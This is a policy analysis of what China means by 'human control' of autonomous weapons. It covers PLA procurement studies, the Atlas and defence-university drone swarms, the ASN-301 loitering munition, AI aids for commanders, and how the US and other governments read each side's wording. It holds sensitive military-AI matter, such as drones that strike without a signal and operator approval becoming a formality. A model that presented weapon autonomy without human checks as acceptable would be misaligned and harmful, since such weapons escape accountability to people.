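In February 2025 they turned to the risks of AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they proposed 20 more terms and that each side defined nine. The most useful Chinese contribution came that December in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in Chinese literature. Li's own definition covers systems that fail to pursue the aims people intended and systems that people cannot effectively supervise or intervene in.

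Li then suggested that lawyers could apply two tests to AI systems by analogy. International courts use these tests to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act.

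A commander who equips the loitering munition, plans its mission and sets its search area has overall control of everything it does. He has effective control of its attack on a particular tank only if he ordered that attack. China's formula requires that relevant weapons be under human control, and either test would fit that wording. A diplomat who wanted a clearer answer could ask Beijing which test it means, using terms that a Chinese military lawyer has already published.

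## What procurement and weapons programmes show

If the PLA takes human control seriously, its purchases and weapons should show some evidence of it. Researchers have looked for that evidence in procurement records, patents, and what Chinese companies and state television reveal about new weapons. They have learned a good deal about what the systems are supposed to do, but much less about who approves an attack.

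### Tenders, contracts and patents

*Harnessed Lightning*, published by Georgetown's CSET in October 2021, gives the most useful count of Chinese military contracts related to AI or autonomy. CSET started with 18,354 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned arms companies had awarded between April and November 2020. It searched the contract names for 14 terms such as "autonomous", "unmanned" and "intelligent", then removed false matches by hand, which left 343 contracts.

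CSET has since published two larger studies of documents from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers contract awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers requests for proposals, in which the PLA invites companies to bid. Reuters also reviewed papers, patents and tenders for an investigation in October 2025.

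| Study | Documents | How the researchers chose them | Share for targeting or command |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | 343 AI contracts | Keywords, then a check by hand | 4% target recognition, 4% command and control |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI contract awards | Keywords and a language model | Not counted; the study is about suppliers |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI requests, a large subset of them read by hand | Keywords and a language model | Deliberately not counted |
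| Reuters | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | Not explained | About two dozen on drones that recognise and track targets |

None of these studies counted how many documents required a person to approve an attack, or how many dispensed with that approval. The 2021 percentages are only for broad types of equipment. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles made up another 35 percent of the contracts, but CSET found it hard to tell remotely piloted aircraft from truly autonomous ones, partly because Chinese engineers often use the terms loosely.

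*We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, by a member of the 2021 team, concluded that China did not appear to be focused on lethal autonomous weapons. The contracts support that conclusion, but they cover only eight months of 2020, and the PLA had marked about a quarter of all the procurement records in the collection confidential or secret.

Probasco and colleagues found that most of the 2023 and 2024 requests about targeting concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the steps that come before anyone decides to attack. However, they left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, and these would probably include any request for a weapon that attacks by itself. They also found requests for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. Such a missile partly selects its target after launch, when the launch crew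 may no longer be able to intervene.

Reuters found that the military was trying to build drones that recognise and track targets and fly in formation "with little human intervention". A drone that tracks a tank may still wait for an order to attack it. Probasco and colleagues point out that the Chinese term for "target", 目标, can also mean any object that a sensor detects, so the English word can mislead.

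We also learn little about major weapons from public notices. The 2,090 awards from 2023 and 2024 that listed a price averaged about $256,000, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the requests were probably for experiments. A tender shows what somebody in the PLA wanted, but neither CSET nor Reuters could establish how much companies had delivered.

Patents are weaker evidence still, because an inventor can patent an idea that nobody builds. Ground News' *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons with Learning from Hawks, Coyotes* cites a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report that China had produced more than 930 patents on swarm intelligence since 2022. Those patents show a lot of interest in making drones cooperate, but drones can do that whether or not a person chooses their targets.

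### Drone swarms

On the day in 2018 that China called for a ban on using autonomous weapons, its air force announced a contest for swarms of fully autonomous drones. The contest would also explore ideas for fighting with them. Kania thought the two announcements showed that the diplomats' commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building autonomous weapons.

She was probably right, although "fully autonomous" may have meant only that the drones would fly together without pilots. The contest is good evidence that the air force wanted swarms, but it does little to show that the air force wanted to remove people from the decision to attack.

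Chinese engineers have since demonstrated a drone swarm that attacks targets. CCTV's *China’s drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026) describes a test of the Atlas system, whose launch vehicle carries the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). The test range had three similar-looking targets. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that an "autonomous strike" would follow, and the drones then hit the vehicle.

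An operator appears in the footage, and CCTV says one person can control up to 96 drones. CCTV does not report whether the operator confirmed the target. Zhang announced the identification and the strike separately, so someone may have approved the strike in between. The strike was also an easy test of human judgment, because there was nothing on the range that the engineers wanted to avoid hitting.

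In a war, how well the operator could check targets would depend less on the number of drones than on the number of targets. If all 96 drones attacked one command post, she could examine it carefully. If they attacked 96 different vehicles within five minutes, she would have about three seconds to check each one, which is hardly enough.

CETC's engineers make a bolder claim in a state media video quoted in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026). They say the drones can complete a mission "even with zero signal" and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". The quoted remarks do not specify whether the mission includes the strike. If it does, nobody could stop the drones once they had lost contact, and they would fall short of China's own 2021 call for humans to be able to suspend such weapons "at any time". If the drones only keep formation and return home, there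 is no conflict. CETC has a product to promote, but it is one of the state-owned companies that won the most contracts in the 2023–24 data, so its claims deserve more weight than a start-up's.

The PLA's National University of Defense Technology has tested a larger swarm. State television reported on January 20, 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, while algorithms assigned tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026, in *PLA Watch*). The drone news site DroneXL (2026) describes the human role as commanding desired effects instead of piloting each aircraft. That resembles the PLA Daily model, in which humans plan and AI executes.

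According to DroneXL, a researcher at the university claimed that the drones could plan their own routes when the enemy jammed them. This claim is more modest than CETC's, and it leaves open whether a jammed drone may choose a new target before the link returns.

Some researchers seem to want less human involvement than either demonstration showed. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms that would strike with minimal human oversight in urban warfare. Ireland's delegate in Geneva thought people should exercise more direct control in cities. But this research may never lead to a weapon, and the researchers do not decide what the PLA's operators may do.

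### Loitering munitions and exports

China already has a loitering munition, the ASN-301, that may come closer to attacking without human approval than any of the swarms. CSET identifies it as a reverse-engineered copy of Israel's Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives onto a radar it detects. The Harpy's crew decides where and when to send it, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks. If the Chinese copy works the same way, people control the mission but not the individual attack.

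This does not depend on recent advances in AI, since the Harpy dates from the last century. It is also less alarming than a drone that looks for tanks, which could mistake a tractor for one, because a military radar gives off a distinctive signal. There is no public information on how the PLA's crews are allowed to use the ASN-301 or whether they can recall it.

Chinese companies now advertise some of the same abilities for much smaller drones. Hosford describes a camera module from Xuzhou Shuotai Technology that fits a small strike drone and has "autonomous target recognition". The product's name does not indicate who gives the order to attack. The company is relatively small and, in Hosford's view, probably looking for PLA contracts.

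Advertisements sometimes suggest a larger human role than their headlines do. CSET reproduces one from Shandong Hie-Tech for software that locks onto a moving vehicle and finds it again after it passes behind cover. The caption mentions "frame selection", which probably means that a person first draws a box around the target on a screen. The company won a navy contract for drones and supporting equipment in 2020, but the contract description does not show whether the navy bought this software.

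Foreign customers hear similar claims. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper had an interest in discouraging buyers, and Kania wrote a few months later that it was difficult to evaluate how sophisticated such weapons were. Sellers also have an incentive to call a drone autonomous even if it can only take off, follow a route and land by itself.

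Exports raise a further problem for China's formula, because the buyer decides how to use the weapon. A Chinese manufacturer could supply a drone with an approval step that the customer could then switch off. Beijing could forbid manufacturers to sell armed drones that allow this. The weapons ban China has proposed would be unlikely to help, since it would cover only weapons that meet the five-part test.

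### Armed ground robots

Chinese state media have released images of armed robot dogs in military drills. Reuters identifies the manufacturer as the Chinese robotics company Unitree, which did not respond to questions about its work for the PLA. The images are good evidence that the PLA has put weapons on walking robots, but they do not show whether a robot or a soldier operating it remotely decided when to fire.

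The PLA's interest in making the robots more independent is easier to document, though the robots in the best example were not meant to shoot. In November 2024, the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that could use AI to search in packs for threats and to deal with explosives. Reuters could not find out whether any company had supplied them.

In February 2025 the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously using an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its advertised autonomy is also mostly for navigation and supporting troops. Reuters did not report finding a robot that combines the abilities of the armed dog, the scouting pack and the self-driving vehicle to hunt soldiers by itself.

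### AI aids for commanders

The documents show a human role most clearly in software that advises officers. In 2020 the PLA's ground force bought decision-making and "human-machine teaming" software for battalion and company commanders from the Chinese AI company 4Paradigm. CSET found adequate details for only a few of the 15 command contracts in its study, and judged that those systems were mainly meant to support human decisions rather than replace them.

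The requests of 2023 and 2024 were more ambitious. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA asked for software to predict political events, help set military objectives, support targeting and coordinate autonomous systems. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. An officer in a headquarters equipped with such software could still make every decision, but he would rely on the software for most of what he knew.

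Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. If it is true, an officer who spent ten seconds checking each scenario would need more than a day, so in practice the officer would have to trust a summary.

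An officer could still refuse the software's recommendation, but his approval might become a formality. If the PLA wants such software partly to make up for weak officers, those same officers would have to notice its mistakes.

Landship Information Technology, which integrates AI into military vehicles, claimed in a February 2025 white paper that its technology could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to carry out operations, which goes beyond giving advice. Reuters does not report whether the company explained when an officer would give approval.

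### How the cases compare with China's words

A strict reading of "human control" requires a person to check each target and approve the attack shortly before it happens. A loose reading requires only that a person set the task and be able to stop the weapon.

| Case | Human role reported | Only claimed, or unknown | Breaches the strict reading? | Breaches the loose reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
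| Atlas swarm | One operator for up to 96 drones | Completing a mission with no signal | Yes, unless someone confirms each target | Yes, if the drones can attack after losing contact |
| Defence university swarm | One soldier for more than 200 drones | What the drones may attack when jammed | Probably, if they attack many targets at once | Not while the soldier can stop them |
| ASN-301 | None published; the Harpy's crew chooses the area and time | Whether a crew can recall it | Yes, if it works like the Harpy | Yes, if nobody can recall it |
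| Armed robot dogs | None published | Who aims and fires | Not if a soldier does | Not if a soldier does |
| AI aids for commanders | An officer decides | How much the officer checks | Only if approval becomes automatic | No |

The ASN-301 is the most likely to breach the strict reading, because the weapon it copies can attack without anyone approving the target. But China never promised in its main position papers that a human would approve each target, so this would not break a promise. A breach of the loose reading would be more embarrassing, because China has asked that humans be able to suspend weapons. CETC's claim about drones with no signal is the best candidate for such a breach, but only if the claim covers attacks.

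None of the cases appears to meet the five-part test. The Atlas swarm picked one vehicle out of three, and the Harpy looks for radars, so neither kills regardless of its target. There are also no reports that these weapons develop abilities beyond what their designers expect. Manufacturers compete to sell weapons that recognise targets accurately, and such weapons are outside China's proposed ban even if their operators do very little.

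These programmes also offer some evidence about why China's wording is vague. Highly autonomous weapons that stay outside the five-part test are what one would expect if Beijing were hedging. The requests for systems to coordinate many aircraft fit the idea that China cares mainly about control by commanders. But CSET's summary of its 2021 findings suggests the PLA may also adopt AI that works on board a weapon, semi- or fully autonomously, because its own networks are vulnerable. A force that expects jamming would have reason to buy both better communication links and drones that can operate without them.

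The same study found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while military-affiliated laboratories worked on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use. This fits the idea that authorship is divided within the PLA as well as between soldiers and diplomats. The reservations and the research may also conflict less than they seem to, because remotely piloted drones need target recognition too.

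Competition with the United States is another plausible motive. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, found that China wants to develop and test swarms faster partly because it sees American drones as a threat. The United States was aiming to field thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, according to Reuters. China's pursuit of autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is unusually insincere about human control.

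### Seeing control from the outside

Suppose the Atlas software has a setting that makes the drones wait until the operator confirms each target. The swarm satisfies the strict reading when this setting is on and may breach it when the setting is off, but the test would look the same on television in both cases.

Human control depends as much on orders as on a weapon's settings. A commander might require human confirmation near a town but not at sea, or in peacetime but not once a war starts. An engineer who took apart a captured drone could learn what its software allowed, but not what the crew's orders were or whether anyone had looked at the screen.

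Outsiders can therefore establish that a weapon is able to attack without human approval much more easily than they can establish that it does so in practice. A propaganda film that shows an operator at a console does not prove human control either, because she may only be watching.

Some documents would be more informative than those researchers have found so far. A tender could specify that the software must not release a weapon until someone in a named role, such as the company commander, has confirmed the target. A training manual could set out what an operator must do when the link fails. A report on an exercise might describe an operator rejecting a target the software had recommended, which would suggest that the PLA expects operators to do more than approve the software's recommendations.

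China could publish such details for one system without revealing much sensitive information. CCTV's report on the Atlas test covered the payloads, the number of drones and the algorithms that keep them from colliding. If it had spent a few more seconds on what the operator did between the identification and the strike, foreign governments would have learned more about human control in the PLA than from another statement in Geneva.

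## How other governments read the wording

Foreign readers have variously taken China's call for human control as an opening for talks, empty words, a tactic to restrain rivals, or support for a ban. Officials mostly comment on Chinese weapons or on rules for AI in general, so any account of how they read the phrase itself is partly inference. Think tanks and campaigners are blunter, but they don't speak for governments.

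### The United States

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, President Trump accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country and gave no example, though China is the most likely target. The accusation directly follows his complaint that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". He was arguing for faster adoption, so the accusation is weak evidence of what American intelligence knows about Chinese operators.

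Less than six months later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented China as a partner in keeping humans involved in military decisions. Both views could be right if Xi offered something new in Shenzhen, but Bessent described no change in Chinese practice. More likely, each statement suited its occasion, since Trump had to justify faster adoption and Bessent was listing the trip's achievements.

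The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces deals mainly with their capabilities. In one earlier edition, which Asia Times summarised, the Pentagon expected the PLA to field "algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030 at "different levels of human-machine integration". That phrase covers both a drone whose operator approves every shot and one that needs no operator. The Department of Defense published the latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), in December 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), it describes Beijing as catching up with the United States in generative AI.

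The Pentagon assessed that "Beijing continues to demonstrate no appetite" for nuclear arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association. This does not show how the Pentagon interprets "human control", but officials who think China has no interest in limiting its nuclear forces are unlikely to see its papers on autonomous weapons as a serious offer.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match an American, British and French commitment that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China had by then been calling for human control of "relevant weapon systems" for more than two years, but the United States evidently did not think this general wording amounted to the same commitment.

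American officials have another reason for scepticism because their government does not want a treaty. In March 2023, Biden administration officials called a ban premature and too narrow and preferred non-binding "best practices", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023). A senior diplomat told the Reuters correspondent Le Poidevin in September 2026 that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. A government that does not want a treaty gains little by testing whether China would sign one, and it can defend its own refusal more easily if it treats China's offer as insincere.

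### Russia, India, Japan and Taiwan

Russia's main concern is whether rules are binding. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure at the UN's first meeting on military AI, in June 2026. Chinese wording that has no legal force and leaves the details to each country does not constrain Russia, so Russian diplomats have little reason to challenge it or ask what it means unless China presses for a precise rule.

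Le Poidevin reported that India, like Russia and Turkey, supports the American view that existing law already governs these weapons and that guidelines are better than a treaty. This position on regulation doesn't show whether India believes China's promise.

After China submitted its 2021 position paper, Megha Pardhi of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, advised readers of Asia Times to take Beijing's talk of regulation "with a grain of salt" because AI is so important to the PLA's plans. She thought China was probably acting because it feared it could not catch up with others or doubted its own capabilities. She also considered whether the PLA had already reached the level it wanted, but thought this unlikely. Since she could explain the proposal whether the PLA was weak or strong, no evidence about the PLA's progress could count against her suspicion.

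Pardhi also noted that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, had warned of the "proliferation" of military AI. She read the word as a nuclear weapons term and inferred that a few countries would dictate the rules for everyone else. An Indian reader has particular reason to make that connection, since India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers. But diplomats also talk about the proliferation of missiles and small arms, so the word alone shows little about China's intentions.

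A loose reading of "human control" would affect Japan and Taiwan sooner than most countries, because Chinese ships and aircraft operate close to them. Their armed forces have to plan for what a Chinese drone could do if nobody approved its attacks. Taiwan has no seat in the Geneva talks, so it cannot ask China's delegates there what "control" means. Japan can, but it hears China's promise alongside hostile rhetoric. When Sun Xiaobo repeated the promise at the UN in October 2026, a Chinese news site reported his speech under a headline that called Japan a prominent threat to regional peace and stability. Both governments are therefore likely to read the wording sceptically, but only a statement from Tokyo or Taipei would confirm that.

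### European governments

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that "Russia and China are moving very fast" and that this made it urgent to develop military AI. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that he compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind. On that view, even a sincere Chinese promise would not help much unless other governments could rely on it.

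European governments are also poorly placed to criticize vague wording, because they use it themselves. According to a comparison of official standards on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British military guidance calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither specifies who must decide what before a strike.

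European states and China can even be on the same side in Geneva. The Guardian's account of the November 2026 Review Conference, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), mentions China and Iran together with European and NATO states, including Ukraine, and describes China as willing to see a new protocol. A European country's defence ministry can therefore prepare for Chinese drones while its diplomats welcome China's support.

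### Governments that want a treaty

Brazil, Ireland and several African states called for safeguards to ensure "meaningful human control" at the September 2026 talks, Le Poidevin reported. China's usual phrase leaves out "meaningful", so its wording gives these governments a reason to doubt that China shares their aim.

Treaty supporters also have a practical reason not to dwell on how China's meaning differs from theirs. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so supporters need China to let negotiations begin, whatever its reasons. The difference will matter once delegates have to specify which human must control which decision. China's five-part test would leave out almost every weapon these states worry about.

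According to Løvold, Pakistan, which buys many of its weapons from China, said the Review Conference's decision on autonomous weapons "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Delegates who share that view have more reason to be angry with Russia than with China, because Russia refused the word "negotiate" and China did not have to refuse anything.

The most generous reading came from a non-governmental group, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which in 2018 added China to its list of countries calling for a ban. The campaign had much to gain from the support of a major military power.

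| Reading | Who has come closest to it | What their position leads them to notice |
|---|---|---|
| An opening for talks | Jake Sullivan in 2024 and Scott Bessent in 2026, for the United States | They had a meeting with Xi to build on or to defend |
| Empty words | Trump's June 2026 memorandum, without naming China; Pardhi, an analyst | Chinese weapons, and the need to keep up with them |
| A tactic to restrain rivals | Kania and Pardhi, both analysts | The PLA's interest in law as a weapon, or its fear of falling behind |
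| Support for a ban | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018 | China's votes and public statements |

Chinese sources offer the most support for the idea that China wants to restrain its rivals. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported that when Li Song presented the 2021 paper, he asked "countries, especially great powers" to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. Chinese delegates later told researchers that they were worried about American weapons without human oversight. But arms control always aims to restrain rivals, so the more important question is whether China would accept the same limits itself, which a speech cannot show.

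### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "human control"

The American standard comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote that even Pentagon officials and world leaders cite this nonexistent requirement (Horowitz 2025, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

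| Question | United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | China: "human control" |
|---|---|---|
| Which human? | Commanders and operators | People, or humankind |
| Over what? | The use of force | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| When? | Not fixed, so possibly well before the strike | "At all times" in some statements, unstated in others |
| How much? | "Appropriate" | Usually unstated |
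| Whom does it bind? | The Pentagon, until the secretary changes it | Nobody; it is a call to all countries |
| What rules support it in public? | Definitions, testing requirements and reviews | Position papers, but no comparable PLA order |

The American term "appropriate" is as vague as any wording in the Chinese texts. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the UN that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. China made much the same argument in 2021, writing that the "necessary" interaction between humans and machines varies with the combat environment.

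The American order is much more specific about the rules surrounding the phrase. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. In a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego summarised the order's other protections, which require weapons to work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation (Gallego 2026).

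Just Security tests the definitions with a hypothetical drone swarm. A brigade launches the drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear from the American order whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that probably belonged to the formation. If they may, the software's guess replaces the operator's original choice of target.

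China's formula is even less helpful. Under it, the drones were under human control if someone could recall them, whichever tanks they hit. The formula is also harder to criticize than the American order, because a critic must first ask which weapons are "relevant". Critics of the American order can at least identify the phrase that fails, "specific target groups", and propose a better one.

The two standards also have different weaknesses. A person could meet China's standard by controlling a system without exercising judgment about its use. The American phrase allows a person to exercise that judgment without keeping control of the system, though the American order partly addresses this by requiring termination.

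Neither standard guarantees that a person will look at a target before a weapon hits it. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group, saw the American revision as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it inadequate to address the ethical and legal risks. The United States still does better in this comparison because it has published an order to its own forces, rather than advice to the world as China has.

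### The 2026 revision of the American directive

That advantage is now less secure. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and requires a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

According to Tan, the government had not published a new version as of late September, and it does not appear to have done so since. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

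The memorandum is ambiguous about the human role. It orders rigorous testing and makes commanders accountable for its civil liberties protections, but it never mentions "human judgment", the central phrase of the directive it says to update. The updated directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals who exercise "authority, direction, and control", and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

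These definitions are close to the idea, which some researchers find in the PLA, that control is exercised by the command. A drone that chooses its own target within limits its commander set is still under the chain of command. If the new directive drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keeps only this language, the American and Chinese standards will be more alike, and both will give less weight to the person who fires or supervises the weapon.

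The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has defenders in Congress. A week after the memorandum, Gallego asked the Pentagon for information about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In June, a Senate panel approved a bill that would write the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether the Senate's language will become law. If it did, a defence secretary could no longer remove the phrase alone, but could still decide what "appropriate" means.

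### How China reads the United States

In 2016, American diplomats defended the flexibility of their standard, and China rejected "human judgement" as vague. Since then, Chinese officials and state media have paid more attention to American conduct than to American wording.

The US gave critics of its military AI policy a lot to object to in early 2026. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of it. The AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and on February 27 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Klare reported that American forces also used an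 AI targeting system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran between February and April.

On March 11, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, condemned American practice as "unrestricted application of AI by the military", in Xinhua's English. The American phrase, "any lawful use", differs considerably from "unrestricted" because it leaves the law of armed conflict in place. The 2023 directive was also in force. But a Chinese official has no reason to trust American lawyers to decide what is lawful, especially in a war that Beijing considers a violation of another country's sovereignty, so he takes "any lawful use" to mean whatever Washington permits itself.

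China's diplomats might once have called the 2023 American directive vague, but Chinese state media later used it against American diplomats to show how far Washington had moved. In September Xinhua relayed the Washington Post's finding that the safeguards the United States and Russia had removed from the Geneva text resembled provisions of the directive, including human judgment in checking weapons.

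Chinese reporting is more lenient toward China. After both China and the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang attributed the American refusal to strategic considerations and described it as a refusal to sign binding international rules, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The declaration was not binding. China's delegate spoke of openness, inclusiveness and the use of military AI in peacekeeping.

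### How each side discounts the other's words

Jin's article is a small example of how each government tends to assume the best possible meaning of its own vague text and the worst possible meaning of the other's.

American officials know how the Pentagon reviews a weapon, and many have worked with officers who would refuse to launch one recklessly. They interpret "appropriate" in light of that experience. Horowitz complains that some of them remember a human-in-the-loop rule that nobody wrote, which may be an extreme case of this. Chinese officials presumably interpret "human control" in light of the PLA's strict command habits and its reluctance to let even officers act independently.

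Neither side has that kind of knowledge of the other. Kania's 2020 Brookings paper, *AI weapons in China's military innovation*, concluded that outsiders could not assess "with high confidence" whether and when the PLA had fielded more autonomous weapons. A planner who cannot find out how a rival uses its drones has to guess, and the safer guess is that no person approves their attacks. If that is wrong, he has spent money on defences he did not need, but if he wrongly assumes that a person approves every attack, his own troops may be too slow to defend themselves.

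Governments can therefore see the same machine differently depending on who owns it. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, Just Security reports, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An American planner may well accept that, but a Chinese planner can't safely assume it's true. Likewise, when Chinese television showed the Atlas swarm identifying and striking a vehicle, an operator was present, but an American planner would be unwise to assume that she had approved the strike. The Chinese planner may also notice that the Pentagon has not directly ruled out deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although no reports describe American forces doing so.

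This caution becomes harmful when each side acts on it, even if neither lies or breaks a promise. Trump's memorandum cites competitors' disregard for human oversight in a passage that argues for removing barriers to American AI. Chinese officers who read it have a new reason to expect fast American weapons and to want their own. The next Pentagon report can then record Chinese progress, which will seem to confirm the original suspicion.

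China and the United States each discount the other's wording, but American policy is easier to check. Anyone can read the 2023 directive, a senator can publicly question its revision, and American campaigners and journalists criticise the Pentagon in detail. Outsiders have no PLA order to examine, so they have better grounds for discounting China's wording than China has for discounting America's. That difference will shrink if the new American directive stays unpublished. China's concern about American conduct also has some basis, because American diplomats helped remove human review of targets from the Geneva text.

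### What has changed a government's reading

It is hard to find a public case in which China's general formula led another government to reassess its weapons. Trump accused competitors of disregarding human oversight even after China's statements of 2021, 2023 and 2025.

The narrower Lima statement on nuclear weapons gave Washington much of what Dean had asked for six months earlier, but there is no sign that it made American officials trust China more on drones or targeting software.

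Judging by the Guardian's description, China's conduct in the 2026 negotiations may also have helped it a little. But that is a newspaper's view, and a government that wants a treaty would learn more by proposing a specific clause and seeing what China's delegates tried to delete.

Evidence that confirms suspicion spreads faster than evidence that eases it. Jiang Bin responded to the American dispute with Anthropic within two weeks, and analysts still cite the Chinese air force's 2018 swarm contest. One bad example is enough to support a worst-case reading, but a good one might be an exception or staged for foreigners.

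Other governments could make more useful requests by borrowing from Gallego's letter to the Pentagon. He asked how it would prevent autonomous weapons from killing friendly troops, what safeguards would protect civilians, and whether allies had been told about such weapons on their territory. Governments could put the first two questions to both Washington and Beijing about a single weapon already in service. The answers might be incomplete or false, but after an accident, investigators could compare them with what the weapon did.
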